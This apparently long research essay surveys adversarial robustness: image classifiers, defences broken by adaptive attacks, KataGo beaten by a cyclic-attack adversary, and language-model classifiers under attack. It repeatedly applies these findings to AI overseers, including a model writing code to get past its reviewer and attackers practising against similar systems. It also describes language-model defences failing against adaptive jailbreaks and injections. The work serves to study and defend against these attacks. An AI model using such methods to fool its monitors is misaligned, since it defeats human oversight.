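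Later papers found other exceptions, in which models rely on a cue that happens to match the label in the training data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that such cues can bend the line into a moon shape. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes a worse case, in which models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse on new data. In one experiment, the colour of handwritten digits usually matched the label, and some of the training labels were wrong. The reversal appeared when networks fitted the wrong labels completely, and stopping the training early restored the normal trend. An overseer trained on noisy human judgements that contain a superficial cue could plausibly have the same problem, even if the model it oversees is not trying to pass its checks.

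### What changes when someone chooses the shift

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line appears at all. The inputs of two classes form two round clouds in a space with d dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. Convert its accuracy to a number z by means of the normal curve, so that z = 0 stands for 50% and z = 2 for 97.7%. A distribution shift changes the spread of the clouds and moves their centres. The result is

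new z = a × z + k × c

The constants a and k describe the shift and are the same for every classifier. c is the cosine of the angle between the direction of the movement and the direction along which the classifier separates the classes. If the movement is unrelated to the classifier, c is typically about 1/√d, which is close to zero when d is large. The new accuracy then depends almost entirely on the old accuracy, and all classifiers fall on one line.

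With a = 1, k = 3 and the 150,528 inputs of a colour photograph, c is about 0.0026 for a movement in a random direction, and a classifier with 97.7% accuracy keeps nearly all of that accuracy. Someone who knows the classifier can choose the direction with c = −1, which lowers z from 2 to −1 and accuracy to 16%. Another classifier that is just as accurate but separates the classes along an unrelated direction would lose almost no accuracy from the same movement. Equal benign accuracy no longer implies equal performance, because the shift now depends on which classifier it was chosen to attack.

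The model is too simple to describe attacks on real networks. If an attacker chose the worst direction for each linear classifier separately, c would be −1 for all of them and they would fall on a new, lower line. But Miller and colleagues note that ordinary training usually gives real networks little or no robustness to adversarial examples, while several other training methods give some, so accuracy alone cannot predict robustness.

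### More data and larger models

Zimmerli and colleagues provide newer evidence from 36 vision models, with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times more training data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2 percentage points, much less than the 13 or so from ten times more parameters. The fitted formulas are:

- success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)
- success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters)

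The data formula gives about 36% at 1.2 million images and 23% at 22 billion. The extra data may explain little of even that modest improvement, because the models with more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times more data was associated with an improvement of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.53 points for ten times more parameters. Data quality also seems to matter. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million curated images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data did slightly worse.

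The study calls its tests attacks, but most of them are random or fixed changes:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two families of semi-transparent geometric masks laid over the picture
- objects cut out and pasted onto a black or patterned background
- standard corruptions such as noise, blur and fog
- paintings, sketches and other renditions of the same kinds of object

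None of these involves using the model's answers or gradients to search for an input on which it fails. They are closer to the corruptions above than to adversarial examples. Zimmerli and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

A model that resists attacks better on average can still be more vulnerable to an attacker who chooses the best method, even from a short list. The study compares versions of CLIP with the same architecture and different training data. Attacks had an average success rate of 24.0% against a version trained on 2 billion filtered images and 27.1% against one trained on 400 million. An attacker who used only the most effective of the 24 listed alterations, a dense mask of circles, would have succeeded 87.7% of the time against the first and 83.0% against the second. This reversal is not general, since a third version,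 trained on 2.5 billion images, did better than the 400-million-image version on both measures.

### Evidence for an overseer

A trend measured on new cases that were not selected to cause errors is evidence about other cases of that kind. Suppose that successive versions of a code-reviewing model get better at finding bugs in projects they have never seen, whose human and AI authors were not trying to hide anything. We can reasonably expect the next version to do well on the next such project. The trend is much weaker evidence of how well it will review code that a model wrote to get past this particular reviewer, because that code depends on the reviewer's weaknesses.

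In one test, Taori and colleagues grouped similar video frames and counted a model as wrong if it misclassified any frame in the group. This test falls between new photographs and adversarial attacks, because the frames are natural but each model is scored on its worst one. On one of the two video datasets, effective robustness on this test had a correlation of 0.84 with effective robustness to attacks. The correlation was about zero for ImageNetV2, which does not select the worst picture for each model. Selection may not fully explain the difference, since neighbouring frames also differ by small changes, much as adversarial examples differ from their originals.

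The other test, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Standard models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. The photographs were hard for the model used to select them but much easier for its successors. Overseers could improve just as fast on a benchmark of mistakes that an older overseer missed, even if no one had looked for the mistakes that the new overseers miss.

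## CIFAR-10 defences: what training against attacks achieved

Classifiers can learn to resist small pixel changes if researchers train them on attacked pictures. Most work on this has used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The best defended classifier correctly labels 93.7% of ordinary test pictures and 73.7% of attacked ones, while an undefended classifier gets every attacked picture wrong. This gain took years of research and a great deal of computing power, and most other kinds of defence failed once someone attacked them properly.

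### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to make its average loss small. The loss is a number that is low when the network gives the right label a high probability. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst permitted version of each picture:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

θ is the network's parameters, f_θ the network, L the loss, x a picture and y its label. The change to the picture is δ, which on CIFAR-10 is usually limited to 8/255 for each pixel value. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss inside the brackets, and the defender chooses θ to solve the minimisation outside them.

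Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with an attack called projected gradient descent. This is close to the iterative attack that Su and colleagues used on ImageNet classifiers. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the current record holder this way:

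1. Add a random change to the picture, within the limit of 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds 8/255, cut it back to 8/255.
5. Go through steps 2 to 4 ten times in all.
6. Adjust the network's parameters to lower its loss on the resulting picture.

Suppose a pixel value starts with a random change of +3/255 and brightening it keeps increasing the loss. The change grows to +5/255, then +7/255, and then stays at the limit of +8/255. Ten steps can cross the whole permitted range, from −8/255 to +8/255, so the attack can reach any permitted value even from a bad random start.

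Each adjustment changes the network slightly, so the program has to attack it again. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, this makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A single-step attack takes far less, but the network may learn to resist only that attack and suddenly lose its robustness to stronger ones, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that failed this way in about half of its runs. An added safeguard prevented the failure in all four runs on CIFAR-10. The resulting small network had a robust accuracy of 50.45%, only 0.46 percentage points higher than the strongest previously published fast method.

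### Similar clean accuracy, very different robustness

A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it. To make such measurements comparable, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard. They test each classifier with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, and run each attack only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. Three use the network's gradients, and one uses only its outputs.

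The leaderboard excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation for every picture. Croce and colleagues argue that such features often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust.

These six entries on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 all have a clean accuracy of roughly 93% to 95%:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
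|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian regularisation, 2020 | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, 2019 | 92.80% | 29.35% |
| Adversarial training with 10 million synthetic pictures, 2023 | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| Adversarial training with 50 million synthetic pictures, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adversarial training with 300 million synthetic pictures, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

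Clean accuracy is almost no help in predicting robustness here, and someone who chose the most accurate of the six would get the only one with no robustness.

Researchers can prove a lower bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, but this has meant accepting lower clean accuracy. One classifier on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, close to the 32.64% measured under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

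### Why many published defences failed

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many defences, described a badly flawed evaluation of a defence published that year at a top computer security conference. The defended classifier had a clean accuracy of 92% on CIFAR-10. When Carlini ran the attack included with the defence's code, accuracy rose to about 100% on the pictures tested. Carlini reasoned that following the gradient in the opposite direction should lower accuracy instead. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

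The 100% was itself a warning sign, since robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

The defence was probably SABRE, though Carlini did not name it in the talk. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes breaking four successive versions of SABRE. Correcting one line of the evaluation code reduced the first version's robust accuracy to 0%. Carlini broke each of the three revised versions with a similarly small edit, the last time by adding a minus sign.

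A common cause of such failures is gradient masking. Most attacks on images follow the gradient to find a harmful change. If a defence makes the gradient vanish, fluctuate randomly or point the wrong way, the attack misses small harmful changes that still exist, and the model appears more robust than it is. According to *MUTEN* (2021), seven of the nine defence papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on gradient masking.

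Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) broke a more sophisticated defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. It makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and lets several layers of the network vote on the label. A rule called CrossMax combines the votes by adjusting the scores and then taking each label's third-highest score across the layers. The defence looked promising because its gradients resembled the objects that the labels describe. An attack that started from a blank picture and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like shapes, as attacks on truly robust classifiers often do.

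Zhang and colleagues attacked the defence in stages, each of which kept the improvements from the one before:

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, prepared on a copy that averages the votes instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Gradients averaged over the defence's random choices | 27.5% |
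| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

Among the stages after AutoAttack, replacing CrossMax caused the largest drop. The attackers only needed the copy to have a usable gradient, even if it was a poor defence, and many of the pictures that fooled the copy also fooled the original. These figures come from only 100 test pictures, but a fall from 62% to 11% is far larger than the variation of two or three points between runs.

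Zhang and colleagues regard adversarial training as the only purely empirical defence that has held up. They also accept two approaches that come with guarantees. The first proves a bound on what an attacker can do. The second classifies many noisy copies of each picture and uses the most common label, which gives a probabilistic guarantee but requires far more computation.

### What an adaptive evaluation requires

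None of the techniques that broke the ensemble defence was new. Its evaluators had to find out which parts of the defence blocked the standard attacks and then design around those parts. A standard suite such as AutoAttack cannot do this for every defence. Zhang and colleagues describe several practices that go beyond running a suite:

- **Look at the loss around a picture.** If it has many sharp spikes, the gradient is a poor guide and a plain attack will probably fail. Around pictures in the ensemble defence, the spikes largely disappeared when the evaluators switched off the randomness.
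- **Test the attack on a problem with a known answer.** One can retrain the network's last layer so that every picture certainly has an adversarial example nearby, and then check whether the attack finds it. The original attack on the ensemble defence passed this test only 60% of the time.
- **Replace or average out whatever blocks the gradient.** The replacement of CrossMax and the averaging over random choices are examples.
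- **Keep trying.** An evaluator should vary the loss, the number of steps and the starting point until further changes stop helping.
- **Check the altered pictures separately.** A second program should confirm that they stay within the budget and fool the original defence.

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack had a bug that allowed changes ten times as large as the budget, which exaggerated the defence's weakness. Stanislav Fort, who co-developed the defence, found the bug. Attack results need checking too, because a low robust accuracy is not automatically more trustworthy than a high one.

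The same problem has recurred with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompts that elicit forbidden answers or insert hostile instructions. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing their defences against a fixed list of known attacks or a generic attack with little computing power. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

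They think language-model defences are evaluated less well than image defences were a decade earlier. One reason is that automated attacks work less well on text, where skilled people still often outperform them. In the talk, Carlini said checking an image defence takes about two days, but probably nobody knows how to check one for a language model.

### How far the best score has risen

The next table shows the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench up to each year, omitting years without a new best. For each entry, it uses the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced.

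| Year | Clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best accuracy under attack rose by 22 points from 2018 to 2020 and by 8 points in the next four years. In the talk, Carlini recalled that a straight line through the early results would have reached about 90% by then. He called the outcome a plateau and noted that researchers had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years. "Plateau" is slightly too harsh, since the best classifier's failure rate under attack fell from 34% to 26% between 2020 and 2024, but no later entry has improved on the 2024 result.

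The network of Bartoldson and colleagues still led the leaderboard in April 2026, with 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) counts 98 robust models on the leaderboard, none published after 2024. It ranks MeanSparse first, with 75.28%, because it uses AutoAttack results alone. MeanSparse adds an operation to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. When attackers replaced that operation with a smooth approximation to compute useful gradients, MeanSparse's robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. The apparent gain of 1.6 points had come from using an attack that did not fit the defence.

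Clean and robust accuracy rose together in these entries, unlike in the ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2017. Once training included attacks, larger networks and more pictures could improve both. The gap between them shrank from 43 points in 2018 to 20 in 2024, so training against attacks can close much of it, but so far not all. The gap is wider on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten. RobustBench lists the leading model there with a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

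Robust classifiers also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared each one with an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar architecture and found that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7.6 points lower on average. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%, and the most robust classifier makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures as they do. Differences in architecture explain part of this gap. Still, a developer whose system is rarely attacked might reasonably prefer the ordinary classifier.

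### Would more computing power be enough?

To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures. They varied the quality of the pictures as well as their number. One of their fitted formulas has this form:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants estimated from the results, though B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Even with perfect synthetic pictures, the estimate of E corresponds to a robust accuracy of only about 90%.

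The formulas were useful at the scale of the experiments. According to them, the previous record holder, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computing power used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing power to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, which raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. With more computing power, they then reached the record of 73.71%.

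They also estimated that matching human performance on attacked pictures would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 leading AI chips. Training the record holder took somewhat more than 10^21 operations.

This estimate extends the curve more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the experiments and assumes the same training method and family of networks. It is strong evidence that solving the problem by scaling up the methods of 2024 would take an impractical amount of compute. It is much weaker evidence about how much compute a better method would need, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient algorithms and better architectures.

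### When the label no longer fits

The predicted ceiling of 90% might reflect a weakness of the networks or a flaw in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore looked at the 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures that their best network misclassified under attack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and then the originals. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions.

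If people got the other 7,371 pictures right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 would score 85.31% on the same pictures. So people, too, would get about 10% of the pictures "wrong". In many of these cases, the attack had changed what the picture shows. For instance, one attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people.

Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 pictures as invalid, meaning the original label no longer fits what the picture shows. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most human raters chose the same wrong label as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Leaving out all 727 raises robust accuracy to 79.49% for the network and an estimated 96.46% for people.

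The benchmark therefore understates the best classifier's robustness only slightly. Invalid pictures account for 28% of the classifier's failures. At least some of the raters could still recognise the pictures behind the other 1,902 failures, which make up about 19% of the whole test set.

The human figures are rough because all three raters belonged to the research team and nobody checked whether people would get the other 7,371 pictures right. The attacks targeted the network, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would do against attacks aimed at them. Guy Gaziv and colleagues had also found that pictures made to attack a robust network fool people more easily than pictures made to attack an ordinary one. Attacks on a better classifier might therefore produce more invalid pictures, whose labels no longer fit.

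### Much larger training runs on ImageNet

CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and the networks in this research are small by current standards. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained much larger networks against attacks, using more than a billion pictures from the web. Their method, AdvXL, saves computing power by training first for a long stage on shrunken pictures with weak attacks of one or two steps, then for a short stage on full-size pictures with three-step attacks.

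The table shows some of their results on ImageNet. The budget was 4/255, and the test was a 20-step attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack. Base, Large and Huge are sizes of vision transformer.

| Network and training pictures | Computing power | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1.3 million | 1× | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large, 1.3 million | 3× | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge, 1.3 million | 11× | 76.5% | 54.9% |
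| Huge, 13 million added | 16× | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Large, 400 million added | 18× | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge, 1.3 billion added | 77× | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With only 1.3 million training pictures, moving from the Large network to the Huge one added almost no robustness. The Huge network helped when it had more pictures, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest scale tested.

The biggest network, with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% on clean images. The previous best robust classifier had scored 59.6% and 78.9%, so the gap between robust and clean accuracy narrowed from 19 points to 13. The bigger network took about 12 times as much computing power as that classifier.

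An undefended CLIP model failed completely against attacks with the same budget, which showed that training on web pictures without attacks does not produce this robustness.

AdvXL trained its networks only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, but it also helped against other attacks. When an attack limited the Euclidean distance instead, the biggest network's accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier classifier trained in the same way. When an attack limited the sum of all pixel changes, the figures were 46.7% and 33.8%. This matters for oversight because nobody can list in advance everything a strategic AI might try. But all three kinds of attack make small pixel changes to a photograph, and attacks that limited the sum still succeeded far more often than the other two kinds.

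These results show that the slow progress on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to what larger training runs can achieve elsewhere. They do not refute the ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted, because a curve that levels off near 90% can still rise steadily at 70%, and the ImageNet tests let attacks change each pixel value by only half as much as the CIFAR-10 tests did.

### From classifiers to multimodal models

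Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, replaced the CLIP network that normally processes LLaVA's pictures with several AdvXL networks. The table gives average scores on two captioning and four question-answering datasets, with 500 pictures from each. The attacks used full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

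| Image network in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE, a CLIP model with some later adversarial training | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL, largest version | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXL, web-scale stage only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

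The version trained only on web pictures and their captions did better than the one later specialised for ImageNet, and it came close to standard CLIP on clean pictures. Its caption score still fell by more than half under attack, partly because the attack budget was twice the one used in training.

Adversarial training failed when Malik and colleagues applied it to LLaVA with the standard CLIP network. On clean images, the caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and accuracy on questions from 54.5% to 36.5%, and attacks still reduced both to zero. In these experiments, adversarial training of LLaVA itself helped only if its image network was already robust.

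The robust models also produced much less toxic text when attackers combined altered pictures with harmful requests, although nobody had trained them for this. Malik and colleagues also found a defence that needs less computation, which is to add random noise to each picture before it is given to an ordinary LLaVA model. This raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, and it still helped when the attack averaged over possible noise. It failed against fully adaptive attackers with complete access, so Malik and colleagues recommend it only when the attacker does not know exactly how the defence works.

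## Superhuman Go programs that lost to weaker opponents

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than any human. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games but lost to a novice. This result counts against the hope, described in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, that adversarial examples only affect immature systems and that a system with human-level skill will understand its task well enough to be no easier to fool than a person.

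That hope seemed reasonable in Go because KataGo learns by playing against itself, so it always trains against an opponent that is trying to win. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then checks these judgments by exploring how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human beyond about 128 visits.

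### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo version of mid-2022. Their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters. The training went as follows:

1. Start with a small network with random parameters. It had six blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40.
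2. Let it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searches ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Train the adversary only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo and switch to a stronger one whenever the adversary wins often enough. After reaching the final version, increase KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits.

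This project's first adversary won by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early. The adversary then passed as well, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games and was trained with only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

In a sample of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of them. The adversary's much smaller network estimated its own chance at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right. A neural network can therefore evaluate such positions. KataGo probably misjudged them because they looked nothing like the games it had trained on.

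Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while the outcome could still change. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. But the new rule created another weakness, because passing is the best move in some positions. A different adversary learned to set up such positions and win from them.

They then repeated the training against the patched KataGo and produced a much more effective adversary. Its training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics chip, or 14.0% of the computing they estimated was used to train KataGo. A later study used a higher estimate for KataGo, which lowers the share to 10%. The adversary played about 1 million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

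### A trap that beginners can see

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary builds a small group and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts that it will win with more than 99% confidence, and it often detects the threat only one move before it loses the ring.

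David Wu, KataGo's creator, hypothesizes that the cause is how the network counts the empty points next to a group. It may do this by passing information from stone to stone. On a ring, this method would not detect a return to the starting stone, so the network would count the same points several times and rate the ring as safe.

Apart from this trap, the adversary plays badly. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and was ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level. Yet it won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The Elo system, which calculates ratings from results, would put a player with that record about 620 points above KataGo:

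400 × log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 623

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so a single rating for each player cannot account for all three results. KataGo's rating measures how well it does against opponents who try to play good Go.

### The effect of more search

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games at the highest setting. These are its results against KataGo without the passing rule:

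| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With the passing rule, KataGo lost 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. The last two rates in the table are uncertain by 10 percentage points or more because each comes from 50 games. Still, 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which is too slow for an everyday defence.

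Wang and colleagues also examined individual mistakes by taking ten games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits and returning to the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a correct move in eight of the ten. But an adversary trained against deeper search set traps that were harder to detect, and the average distance between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, even a billion visits did not produce a correct move. This sample is tiny and contains only games that the adversary won, but it shows that avoiding some traps would take far more search than is practical.

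As KataGo improved at ordinary play, it also became somewhat more robust. Without search, an older version lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random, while the 2022 version lost at most 45% of its games to any of several such crude attacks. A few visits of search made both versions much harder to beat this way. Someone who had tested only these attacks would have seen robustness improve with skill and might have expected the trend to continue.

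### Other programs and human players

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

People could use the attack much more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against a KataGo bot that someone else ran on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several more programs.

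The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a handicap in his favor. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin received two extra stones and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Many observers had expected him to win one game at most. He reportedly planned to avoid fights and secure territory. The versions and settings of KataGo differed between these games, but Shin needed a head start to win by ordinary means, while an expert who knew the trap could give KataGo a much larger head start and still win.

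### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits. They guessed from the trend that a 90% win rate might take about 10,000 GPU days.

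Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. All three stopped or greatly weakened the original adversary, but new adversaries beat each of them:

- **Training on hand-picked positions.** This was the developers' own defence, after another seven to twelve months of training.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times.
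- **A different kind of network.** Most strong Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

The table shows the new adversaries' results. The compute column gives the compute used to train each adversary and any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the program it attacked.

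| Defence | Type of attack | Compute | Win rate (visits of the defended program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% (512) |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary of the series | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
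| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from taking a stone back. The other attacks vary the ring's size, its location or the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, and an amateur could defend against all of these attacks.

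The May 2024 attack took less compute than the earlier guess would suggest. The new adversary started from the one that had won 47% of games a year before, and needed only about 290 more GPU days of training to win 75% against a KataGo with much more defensive training. The networks had different designs, so the comparison is imperfect, but it provides no evidence that the defence was making attacks require a prohibitive amount of compute.

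Nine rounds of training made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply. The separately trained adversary almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits, although the last adversary of the series did not. But the original KataGo beat the defended version in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, so the defence had weakened KataGo's ordinary play. This trade-off is not inevitable in principle, since a perfect Go player would be both strong and robust.

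The transformer had far less training than KataGo, so its result has to be read differently. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. The 467% is high mostly because it includes the compute used to train the original adversary, which was four times the transformer's. The additional training took 409 GPU days, about 73% of the transformer's compute. Without that additional training, the original adversary still won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, so convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, in which a program only plays against an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots.

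*ResTNet* (2024) combines the two kinds of network and reports a large reduction in the original adversary's success rate, which had averaged 70.44%. This is a weak test, because every defence in the follow-up study that trained on the original attack also resisted it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so faster ways of finding attacks might make this kind of training work better.

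### From Go to oversight

KataGo's network judges who is winning, which is similar to part of an overseer's job. Its judgements were good enough for superhuman play but failed in positions that an adversary had learned to create. The adversary reached these positions through legal moves, whereas an attack on pixels tampers with the input directly. Similarly, a model that submits code to an AI reviewer can influence the verdict only through that code. If the Go results carry over, a reviewer that is better than any human at finding bugs could still approve flawed code from a much less capable model that had trained against it.

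However, the attack depended on conditions that an overseer's developers can partly control. KataGo was frozen, so it could not learn from its defeats, while the adversary could play it any number of times with no penalty for losing. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is looking for an exploit.

Restricting access to an AI overseer may give only limited protection. Pelrine beat a bot that the adversary had never trained against, using a weakness the adversary had found in a public copy of KataGo. An attacker who can practice without limit against a similar system may therefore not need to practice against the overseer itself, and AI overseers that share training methods or a base model could be similar enough.

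## Language-model classifiers of increasing size under attack

Most AI overseers read text and return a verdict, unlike KataGo, which evaluates board positions. Howe and colleagues tested language models on this kind of task, the largest more than 1,800 times the size of the smallest. Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others, and accuracy on ordinary texts did not show which tasks these were. Training on attacked texts made models of every size much more robust, but an attacker could still offset a doubling of the defender's computing power with less than a doubling of their own.

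### Seven tasks and three attacks

Howe and colleagues tested models from two families. Pythia is a set of research models with similar designs and the same training data, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. The Pythia classifiers had from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is a newer and more capable family, tested at sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They replaced the part of each model that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the model on 20,000 examples of a task.

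The table shows the accuracy of the smallest and largest Pythia models on unattacked texts, taking the worst result where there were several runs.

| Task | Question | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |
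| PasswordMatch | Do two passwords match? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations is the assistant more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% |
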